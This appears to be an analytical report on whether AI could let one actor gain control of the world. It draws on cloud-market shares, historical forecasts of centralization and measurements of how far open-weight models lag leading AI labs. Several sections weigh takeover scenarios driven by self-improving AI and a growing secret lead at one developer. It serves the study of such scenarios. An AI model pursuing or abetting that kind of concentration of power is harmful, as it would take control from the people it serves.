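|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX | not listed | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | not listed | 2% each | 12 |

These companies contribute 1,346 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the many smaller ones would add about 20. A market of about seven equal-sized firms would have the same total, which is below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

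No single cloud company is increasing its lead, either. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reports that the three leaders together had 61% of the market in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. Their 2026 shares total 61% again, and the biggest company lost three percentage points in a year. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge, so the leaders could regain market share.

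The index would be higher if it grouped companies by the government they answer to. The American companies in the table together have 74% of the market, which would contribute 5,476 points if they acted as one. They compete hard with one another, so this figure is relevant only to what the US government could make them do.

Market share also doesn't give cloud companies the means to defend themselves, so even Amazon, the largest in the world, is far from being a singleton. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes drone strikes in March that damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain at the start of a war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Amazon's customers had to move their work to its data centres elsewhere.

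### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Even when a market has several suppliers, each customer may depend on one. On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service and many of its other office programs stopped working for customers around the world. ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026) reports problems in 74 countries and territories within an hour. A judge in Manchester sent a jury home, and British police could not receive crime reports online. In January, Microsoft had reported more than 450 million paid commercial subscriptions to these services.

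The cause was a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's email system. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the defect came from a software change that began rolling out in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests missed it because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. The company's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat program had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

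Having many servers did not help because they ran the same faulty software, a danger Nottingham calls monoculture. The defect was specific to Microsoft's configuration and the email protocol kept working, so organizations that used another provider could still email one another.

The outage does not prove that small systems are more reliable. If 1,000 organizations each run their own email and each loses one day a year at random, about three are down on a typical day. If they all share a service that fails for one day every two years, each loses half as much time, but all of them, including courts, police and hospitals, lose email on the same day. Nottingham suggests asking how easily users could switch to another supplier or use two at once. Few organizations keep a second email system ready.

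### The computer utility, late and in part

Cloud computing looks a lot like the computer utility of the 1960s, including McCarthy's idea of paying only for the capacity used. But Amazon did not start renting out computers this way until 2006, though Irwin had reported that it was expected to take ten years. The market was still small in the 2010s. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40 Amazon Still Increases its Share* (2017) put quarterly revenue at $12 billion, a fourteenth of the 2026 level.

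The shared plants also returned for a different reason from the one the forecasters gave. The forecasters had expected giant computers to calculate more cheaply than small ones, but a cloud data centre holds thousands of fairly ordinary machines. It saves money by buying in bulk, automating maintenance and pooling customers, so its savings resemble Insull's more than Grosch's. Communication also became so cheap that its cost no longer cancels the savings from sharing.

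Companies have kept their own computers, which General Electric expected them to give up. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate that the cloud and companies' on-site machines each handled 36% of computing workloads in 2025. People also own billions of phones and personal computers, many far more powerful than the mainframes that were supposed to serve whole cities.

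Greenberger's forecast of one or two giant firms was closer to the truth, but it still overestimated concentration. The top two cloud companies have 45% of the market, and a third company is gaining on them. The large shared plants that were forecast arrived late and handle only part of the world's computing, and the forecast monopoly has not formed.

### Forecasts that central power would dissolve

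Some of the internet's early enthusiasts made the opposite mistake and expected too little central control. The best-known example is *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* by John Perry Barlow (1996), who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Barlow told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather", and said that they had no methods of enforcement worth fearing. He wrote that efforts by China, Russia, the United States and four other countries to police the network at their borders might succeed for a short time, but would fail once digital media covered the world.

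Digital media spread around the world, but governments kept much of their power. China still blocks many foreign services, and Synergy's 2017 ranking of the leading cloud companies was similar in every region except China. Barlow was right that people would be able to copy and distribute information at almost no cost. His declaration also attacked established media companies, but it did not mention that new companies might come to control how people find information.

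Barlow was protesting the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which restricted indecent language online. The Supreme Court struck down the act's main indecency rules the following year. But the act also required local telephone companies to connect new services, so the independence Barlow celebrated depended partly on government regulation.

Twenty years later, Barlow still defended the declaration. Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* describes him as arguing that the internet tends toward independence in the long run. That forecast, like the prediction of an eventual singleton, has no deadline.

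Blockchains later raised similar hopes. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep and check together, without a bank or other central bookkeeper. One person could try to take over by pretending to be thousands of participants. To make this expensive, Bitcoin gives participants influence in proportion to their computing power, and some other blockchains do so in proportion to the currency they put at risk. Nottingham observes that many cryptocurrencies nevertheless have concentrated voting or mining power, concentrated wealth, and little variety in their software.

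Bitcoin's rules help to explain why its record-keeping became concentrated. About every ten minutes, one participant wins the right to add a batch of transactions and collects a reward. Someone with a millionth of the network's computing power would expect to win about once every 19 years. Most small participants therefore join pools that share the rewards, and a few pool operators put together most of the batches. Participants can easily leave a pool, which limits its operator's power, but the operators still have more influence than ordinary participants.

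These failures count against the idea that forecasters always lean toward centralization, because experts in the 1990s made mistakes in both directions. In a 1995 book, Microsoft's Bill Gates wrote that the internet was not the information highway he imagined, though it might be the beginning of one. He had underestimated an open network that no company had planned, and his staff changed his mind by the end of that year. At about the same time, Barlow was overestimating such a network's effect on governments.

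The errors are hard to combine into one measure, because Barlow was writing a manifesto while Greenberger and Irwin were assessing an industry, and because people remember all three partly for their bold claims. But the forecasters tended to err in the direction of their own interests or hopes, as General Electric had with time-sharing. AT&T owned a network of reserved lines when it dismissed packet switching, and Barlow, who wanted governments to leave the internet alone, predicted that they would have to.

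## Whether these histories tell us anything about AI

Someone who doubts that one actor will control AI could turn the histories of computing, electricity and the internet into an argument:

1. Past forecasts of central control over a new technology failed.
2. AI resembles the technologies in those forecasts.
3. Forecasts of central control over AI will therefore probably fail too.

The first premise is true of computing but not of electricity, and the second is true of only some features of AI. The argument also relies on failed forecasts of a monopoly, such as Greenberger's, as evidence against a singleton, which is a different kind of control.

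### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Only computing clearly fits the first premise. Electricity generation did centralize, and a few companies came to dominate search and social media. Barlow's forecast about the internet failed because he expected too little central control.

A critic who picks cases because power dispersed in them learns almost nothing about how often power disperses. Suppose it disperses in either 80% or 20% of technologies, and we don't know which. If we draw three technologies at random, the chance that power dispersed in all three is 51% at the higher rate and 0.8% at the lower, so that result would favour the higher rate by a factor of 64. But someone who looks for three technologies in which power dispersed will find them at either rate, so finding them isn't evidence for one rate over the other.

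The American telephone industry went from competition to monopoly. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the business, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones. AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. Under antitrust pressure it agreed in 1913 to connect them, but a 1921 law let regulators approve telephone mergers that antitrust law might have blocked. By the 1930s the Bell companies had about four-fifths of American telephones, and they kept most of the market until a government lawsuit broke up the company in 1984. A prediction of monopoly made in 1907 would have held for more than half a century. But the monopoly covered only the United States, and a court had the power to break it up.

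The manufacture of advanced chips also became concentrated, even as cheap chips spread computing to billions of people. Around 2001, more than 20 companies could make the most advanced chips. By about 2020, only three could: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Each generation of chips needed a more expensive factory, and fewer companies sold enough chips to pay for one. A factory for the most advanced chips now costs more than $20 billion.

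Nuclear weapons are the closest case to a decisive strategic advantage, yet the United States did not turn its four-year monopoly into control of the world. The monopoly was limited, since the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, had thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to catch up. Later forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today.

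In these six cases, supply often ended up in few hands, but no company or state gained control of the world. The cases therefore contradict a general rule that monopoly forecasts fail, but they fit the narrower claim that concentration in one technology does not produce a singleton. The sample is small, and the cases overlap because supporters of the computer utility copied the idea from electricity, the internet links computers, and computers run on chips. A fairer sample would include every technology that people at the time expected to centralize, whatever happened later.

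### Five features that affect concentration

We can ask what made power concentrate or disperse in each case, and whether AI shares those causes, instead of counting cases. The table compares five features. "Smallest efficient scale" means the size of the smallest plant or network that can compete on cost with larger ones.

| Technology | Smallest efficient scale | Do small units get cheaper faster than large ones? | Ease of copying | Investment by users | State action |
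|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Rose to a regional power station | No | Generators easy to buy, wires expensive to duplicate | High: new factory layouts | Protected local monopolies, broke up holding companies |
| Computing, 1965–1995 | Fell to a desktop machine | Yes | Easy, once anyone could buy a microprocessor | High: new programs and procedures | Considered regulating a utility |
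| Internet services | Tiny for a website, huge for a search engine | Yes for websites, no for search | Protocols free, users and data hard to win | Moderate | Paid for early links, required connection |
| Telephone | Rose to a national network | No | Equipment easy after the patents expired, network hard | Low | Allowed mergers, later broke up Bell |
| Leading-edge chips | Rose to a factory costing over $20 billion | No | Very hard | Low | Subsidies and export controls |
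| Nuclear weapons | A national program | No | Principles known, material hard to make | Low | Treaties and sanctions |
| AI | Huge for training a leading model, modest for running one | Yes for matching old models, no for leading | Easy with the trained model, hard without it | High | Export controls on chips, much else undecided |

Computing dispersed because the price of small machines fell faster than that of large ones, and because thousands of companies could buy the same microprocessor. AI only partly fits this pattern, because matching an existing model takes less computing power each year while training a leading one takes more. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard was falling by about two-thirds a year, while the amount used in the largest training runs was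 growing about 4.5-fold a year. At those rates, if a leading model takes 100 units of computing power to train, matching it a year later takes about 33, but training the new leading model takes 450.

AI could therefore end up like electricity, with a few large producers and users everywhere. AI producers would be less confined to regions, though, because a data centre can serve customers on another continent, while electricity companies stayed regional partly because of the cost of wires. But a trained model, unlike a power station, can be copied in hours by anyone who obtains it and run on their own chips.

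The investment users must make mostly affects how fast a technology spreads. The IMF (2025) points out that steam power, electricity and computing delivered their full benefits only after users had reorganized their work. But this need to reorganize did not determine how many suppliers there would be, since electricity generation centralized while factories were still adapting.

Governments created monopolies and broke them up. They could do this because no electricity, telephone or computer company became strong enough to defy them. Nuclear weapons could have made their owner that strong, but governments owned them from the start. Private companies are developing the most advanced AI, so a government that wants the same control will have to take it or negotiate for it.

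### The case for slow diffusion

The fullest defence of the second premise is in *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, in four steps. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organizations and laws change to take full advantage of them.

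Each step has its own limits on how fast it can go. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, for example, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a study of August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Those figures are more than two years old, but they show that many people can try a product without using it much.

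Slow diffusion would make a single winner less likely, because followers would have more time to catch up before the leader gained much from its invention. The leader would also find it harder to work in secret. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AI 2027, where a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with the normal view, where progress depends on feedback from real use. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, adds that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, too many to keep its methods secret. It also argues that a lead of a few months matters less than how well a country puts AI to use.

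The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* also rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. It argues that limits on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck. This argument is more convincing for copying a finished model than for training a new one, since training the best models takes huge numbers of chips that few factories can make.

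Kapoor and Narayanan's view supports the argument from history less than it seems to. They say they assume AI is similar enough to past technologies for the usual patterns to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise, so their essay doesn't prove the similarity. They also list concentration of power among the risks of normal AI, so they don't predict that power will disperse.

More importantly, they accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. The journalist Derek Thompson, who greatly admires the essay, accepts its account of slow economic change but is much more worried about dangerous uses. An attempt to take over the world would be an attack, so hospitals' slowness to adopt AI would do little to stop it. For attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a separate argument, that AI often helps defenders more than attackers because defenders can search their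 own systems for weaknesses first. Past adoption rates don't show whether that will stay true.

### A technology that speeds up its own improvement

None of the six technologies could do most of the research needed to improve itself, and none could pursue a goal without people to operate it. Computers have long helped engineers design better computers, but the engineers still did most of the thinking.

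MacAskill and Moorhouse use the photocopier to show why such feedback usually has little effect. Xerox released the first successful office copier in 1959, and it saved researchers trips to the library. Some of those researchers were designing the next copier, so the machine sped up its own improvement, but by so little that the effect died out almost immediately.

AI research could also yield smaller and smaller gains. Suppose the first AI systems that do AI research double the performance of the next generation, that generation improves performance by 50%, the one after by 25%, and so on. Performance would level off at less than five times its starting level. If every generation doubled performance instead, it would be about 1,000 times higher after ten generations. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI would keep accelerating its own progress, based on how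 much research effort has improved software in the past.

They expect very fast change even if it doesn't. They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, slightly less than doubling every year. In their conservative case, total research effort grows fivefold every year in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They admit that laboratory work and equipment would hold some fields back, but think that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance far enough to make up for it.

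Speed alone doesn't favour a single winner. If everything in the 1940s had happened ten times faster, the four-year American nuclear monopoly would have lasted about five months, and the Soviet Union would have caught up after the same amount of American progress. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, history changes course only if some things speed up more than others. If American weapons research had gone ten times faster while the Soviet program kept its normal pace, the United States would have made 40 years' worth of progress in those four years.

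Self-improving AI could create this kind of imbalance, as in Bostrom's growth model, if only one developer had it. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, people who expect a dominant winner think AI might overcome shortages of computing power by designing better chips. The lead would keep growing only if rivals could not soon start the same process.

AI that can act by itself might also shorten the delays that earlier technologies faced, because it could do much of the work of redesigning factories and rewriting programs. In a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that many of the limits on AI, such as laws and slow institutions, lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. These limits seem strongest where AI needs someone's permission, as in medicine, and weakest where its owner can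 act in secret, as in hacking or weapons research.

Neither side can prove its case from history. AI Snake Oil concedes that self-improvement might be possible and might cause some sudden changes. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects a self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models so capable that the limits Kapoor and Narayanan describe no longer matter. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether AI will follow the same pattern as electricity than about the history of electricity.

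### What the absence of a past singleton proves

No one has ever ruled the whole world. Even the British Empire, the largest in history, governed only about a quarter of the world's land and people at its height.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn this record into a probability. If something has not happened in n periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2) in the next one. Counting the roughly 50 centuries since the first states gives a singleton a chance of 1 in 52, or about 2%, in the next century. Counting all 3,000 or so centuries of human existence gives about 0.03%. The answer depends on where the count starts, and the rule assumes that the next century will be like the earlier ones, which is what people disagree about.

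The historical record is weak evidence about the effects of a cause that has never existed before. One theory might be that self-improving AI would lead to a singleton, and another that it would not. Nobody in the past had such AI, so both theories predict the same history, and that history isn't evidence for one over the other. Similarly, in early 1945, thousands of years without a bomb that could destroy a city were no reason to doubt that an atomic bomb would work.

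Historically, ordinary advantages have not been enough to produce a singleton. States with better ships, guns or factories still faced distance, rebellions, hostile coalitions and rivals who copied them. Anyone who predicts a singleton has to explain which of these obstacles AI would remove, and give evidence that it would. To move from 2% to 50%, a person would need evidence that is 49 times as likely if a singleton is coming as if one isn't. A detailed story is far weaker evidence than that. A measured lead that kept growing as AI did more of the research would be much better evidence.

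A very low estimate also needs a defence. Kapoor and Narayanan think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, so it makes sense to treat the two views separately. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, in which case the chance of a singleton this century is 1%, and a 30% chance that self-improvement breaks the pattern, in which case it is 30%. The total is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from the second case. Doubling the 1% taken from history would add less than one percentage point to the total, while doubling the chance of a singleton in the second case would add nine. More research on past technologies would therefore change the estimate much less than evidence about how AI is developing.

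## How long a technical lead in AI lasts

In late 2026, the best AI models on the market were about three months ahead of the best open-weight model on general tests, and six or seven months ahead in cybersecurity. The leading American companies were even closer to one another. The value of such a short lead to anyone seeking control of the world depends on how much AI improves in those months.

### How test scores become a lag

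*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), compares models from different years using an index that puts them on one scale. It measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the release of the open model's weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on November 4, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level on September 1, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

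By December 3, the same model was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so lags measured at release understate the follower's usual lag. If a follower releases a model every four months and is always two months behind on release day, its lag grows to six months before the next release and averages four months.

Closed models also improve in steps, so a one-point difference in an open model's score can change its measured lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scored 300 in January and a new one scored 340 in June. An open model that comes out in July with a score of 300 is six months behind, but one with a score of 301 is only one month behind.

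The research organization Epoch AI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones on each day of a period, then averages the results. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months. It counted an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. Requiring a higher score would have made the lag six months.

### What the scores leave out

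A test can only separate models within its range. Two models that pass every test look equal even if one is far better, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. The paper links many tests into one scale, so that hard tests can take over where easy ones stop being useful, but there may be no harder test at the top of the range. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the testing organization METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

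Developers can also tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem, because a developer can use a model in its own research long before releasing it. If the leader waits four months to release its models and the follower releases at once, a three-month lag between public releases means a real lag of seven months. If both wait four months, the real lag is also three months.

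OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and assist people. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) finds the measure useful for research but warns of drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. Pretraining loss does not capture anything a model learns in later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI and Anthropic also measure loss on different text, so the figures cannot show which company is ahead.

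### The gaps in 2026

Epoch's scores for the spring of 2026 allow a comparison of closed developers. The last column applies Raschka's method to them and to one open model, Kimi K2.6:

| Model | Company | Release | Score | Time behind the first public model to score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 19 | 156.6 | None, took the lead |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 8 | 155.1 | 2 months |
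| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 16 | 156.2 | 2 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | Moonshot | April 20 | 151.6 | 5 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23 | 159.4 | None, extended OpenAI's lead |

Google's lead lasted two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5. The margins of error for the four closed models overlap, so even their order is uncertain. The table also leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations that April. Including it might have put Anthropic first.

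Anthropic was in the lead by November, when its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the other model in the top two. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put it in the lead, and that a similar speed-up at Anthropic in late 2025 let it overtake OpenAI. Leading in one year therefore did not guarantee leading in the next, contrary to the assumption behind OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

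In Raschka's comparison, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry found that the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged the model strong at one important skill, building complete attacks without human help, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do this.

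### No clear trend since 2024

Whether the open-weight gap has grown or shrunk depends on who measures it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in its October 2025 estimate and four months in May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that the gap narrowed sharply. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a narrower gap in cybersecurity, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

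| Source | Subject | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Raschka | General ability, at release | 71 days (Llama 3.1, 2024) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability, at release | Nearly 10 months (December 2024) | 2 to 3.5 months (mid-2026) |
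| AISI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |

Measures of the lag can differ widely for the same period because a single good model can change it sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap at its widest in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at its narrowest one month later, around the release of DeepSeek-R1.

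The research firm SemiAnalysis says the gap moves in cycles, in which a leader jumps ahead and others then copy the advance. Comparing the start of one cycle with the end of another will show an apparent trend, so a change of a month or two in the gap means little.

### What helps followers catch up

Followers learn from published research and from people who change jobs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Followers also know where to spend their effort once they have seen that something works. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors followed within months.

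Copying still takes time. A follower that completely understood a new model on release day might need another three months to train its own, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. Ideas and staff also move both ways between leaders and followers, and the richest companies can usually pay researchers more.

#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower might collect a million answers to hard problems from the leader's model, including the reasoning, and train its own model to produce similar text. The follower doesn't have to discover the method that made the leader's model good.

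DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into smaller models. Epoch reports that R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, one with 7 billion scored 49.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. But the smallest model scored 83.9% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 97.3%, so distillation can make a small model look much closer to its teacher on one test than on another.

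Epoch roughly estimates that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times as far across a broad range of abilities, but probably not ten times. Distillation alone would therefore probably not offset a spending gap as large as Anthropic's in 2025, when it spent over ten times as much on computing as two Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. A follower that relies on distillation can get close to the leader but cannot easily overtake it. It also needs access to the stronger model's answers, which it loses if the leader stops selling its best models.

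#### The falling cost of matching an old model

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that the computing power needed to match an old model falls by two-thirds a year amounts to a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Newer estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculates 16-fold to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025, including the later stages of training. At these rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have to wait this long before it could train a model as good as the leader's current one:

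| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

All these waits are longer than the lags on general tests. One likely reason is that the leaders use most of their computing power for experiments and serving customers, so the gap in computing power used for a single model is smaller than the gap in budgets. Distillation could account for some of the rest. If it tripled a follower's efficiency, the 15-month wait would fall to 8 months, unless the sixfold estimate already includes some of that gain.

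Some of the improvement in training efficiency comes from public methods and data, which anyone can use. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold. That is slightly less than doubling every year, well below the other estimates. The experiment covered only small models and the first stage of training, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between the estimates comes from secret methods.

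Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, is 5 × 10²⁶, yet Grok 4 scores lower on Epoch's index than the Claude models of early 2026. A follower might therefore catch up by learning the right methods instead of buying as many chips as the leader. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find those methods.

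### What keeps a leader ahead

Companies try to keep their best methods secret. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests Anthropic believes it knows things its competitors don't, though outsiders can't tell how many months of lead that knowledge gives it.

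Some methods also work better for companies with more computing power. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a hypothetical technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A competitor with less computing power could copy this technique perfectly and still gain much less from it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that developers of closed models could train directly on feedback from their users, which the maker of a downloadable model may never see.

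A sudden advance can lengthen a lead overnight. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity.

#### AI that does AI research

The strongest reason to expect a lead to last is that AI may speed up its own improvement, as it does in Bostrom's growth model. Epoch warns that leading companies could run more of the best AI systems for research than their competitors, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

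Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic, which sells AI, has an interest in a high number, so the steep rise is more informative than the exact level.

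If Claude did its 26% share of the research instantly and people needed as long as before for the other 74%, the same research would take 74% of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, since people have to check Claude's work and experiments still have to wait for chips. It could be larger if Claude also made people faster at the rest.

Researchers disagree about how much faster staff would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* cites Anthropic's estimate of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain the company had observed. The post's own guess is fivefold. If Anthropic is right, automated research has barely begun to affect the race. A doubling could be close if fivefold is enough and the observed fourfold gain is real, though the post doubts that it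 is.

### What a three-month lag is worth

A lag in months can be converted into a lead in capability. If capability doubles at a steady rate, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, the leader is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as a rival three months behind. With monthly doubling, the same gap makes the leader 2³, or 8, times as capable.

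| Capability doubles every | Lead with a 3-month lag | Lead with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

A short lag therefore indicates diffusion only if progress is not accelerating. If the doubling time fell from four months to one and followers stayed three months behind, a chart of lags would not show that the leader had pulled far ahead.

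The formula requires a measure of capability for which doubling is meaningful, which rules out index points. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates from METR's data that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length doubles every 5.5 months. The task length for closed models is therefore 1.74 times that for open models, or about 12 hours compared with 7.

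A cybersecurity study that The Decoder describes found that open models lagged closed ones by 5.7 months, and that the length of tasks models could handle doubled in the same amount of time. Closed models could therefore handle tasks twice as long as open models could. Handling tasks twice as long does not mean having twice the power, and in the Lag-Attack-Defense model even a large lead matters only if an attack succeeds before the follower's defence is ready.

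Mozilla also found that open models were improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such forecasts are fragile because they rest on few models and ignore how the gap widens and narrows in cycles.

#### Whether progress is already accelerating

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Anthropic later found another acceleration on its own version of the index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, under one way of fitting the trend, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. A follower 8 points behind would lag by 6.2 months at the slower rate but only 3.3 months at the faster one. Acceleration can therefore make a lag look much shorter when the follower hasn't come any closer.

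Placing the change one model later, at Opus 4.6, gives a growth rate of 67.4 points a year instead of 28.8, so the size of the acceleration is very uncertain. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital notes that capability scores have not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

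How long a lead lasts depends as much on its cause as on its size. nostalgebraist doubts that automated research explains Anthropic's acceleration, because OpenAI had a similar one in 2024, when AI could not yet do much research. A simpler explanation is that both companies learned to train reasoning models on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later. If so, other developers can probably learn to do it too. An acceleration would be much harder to copy if it came from unreleased AI systems doing a company's research.

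### Readings that would point each way

The clearest warning of concentration would be a growing gap between the models that a leading company uses internally and those it sells. A company could make this gap visible by publishing the dates when its internal and public models first reached each level on a standard index. If the gap grew from two months to eight, the lags between companies' public models would be a poor measure of who was ahead. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which could make it possible to measure the gap.

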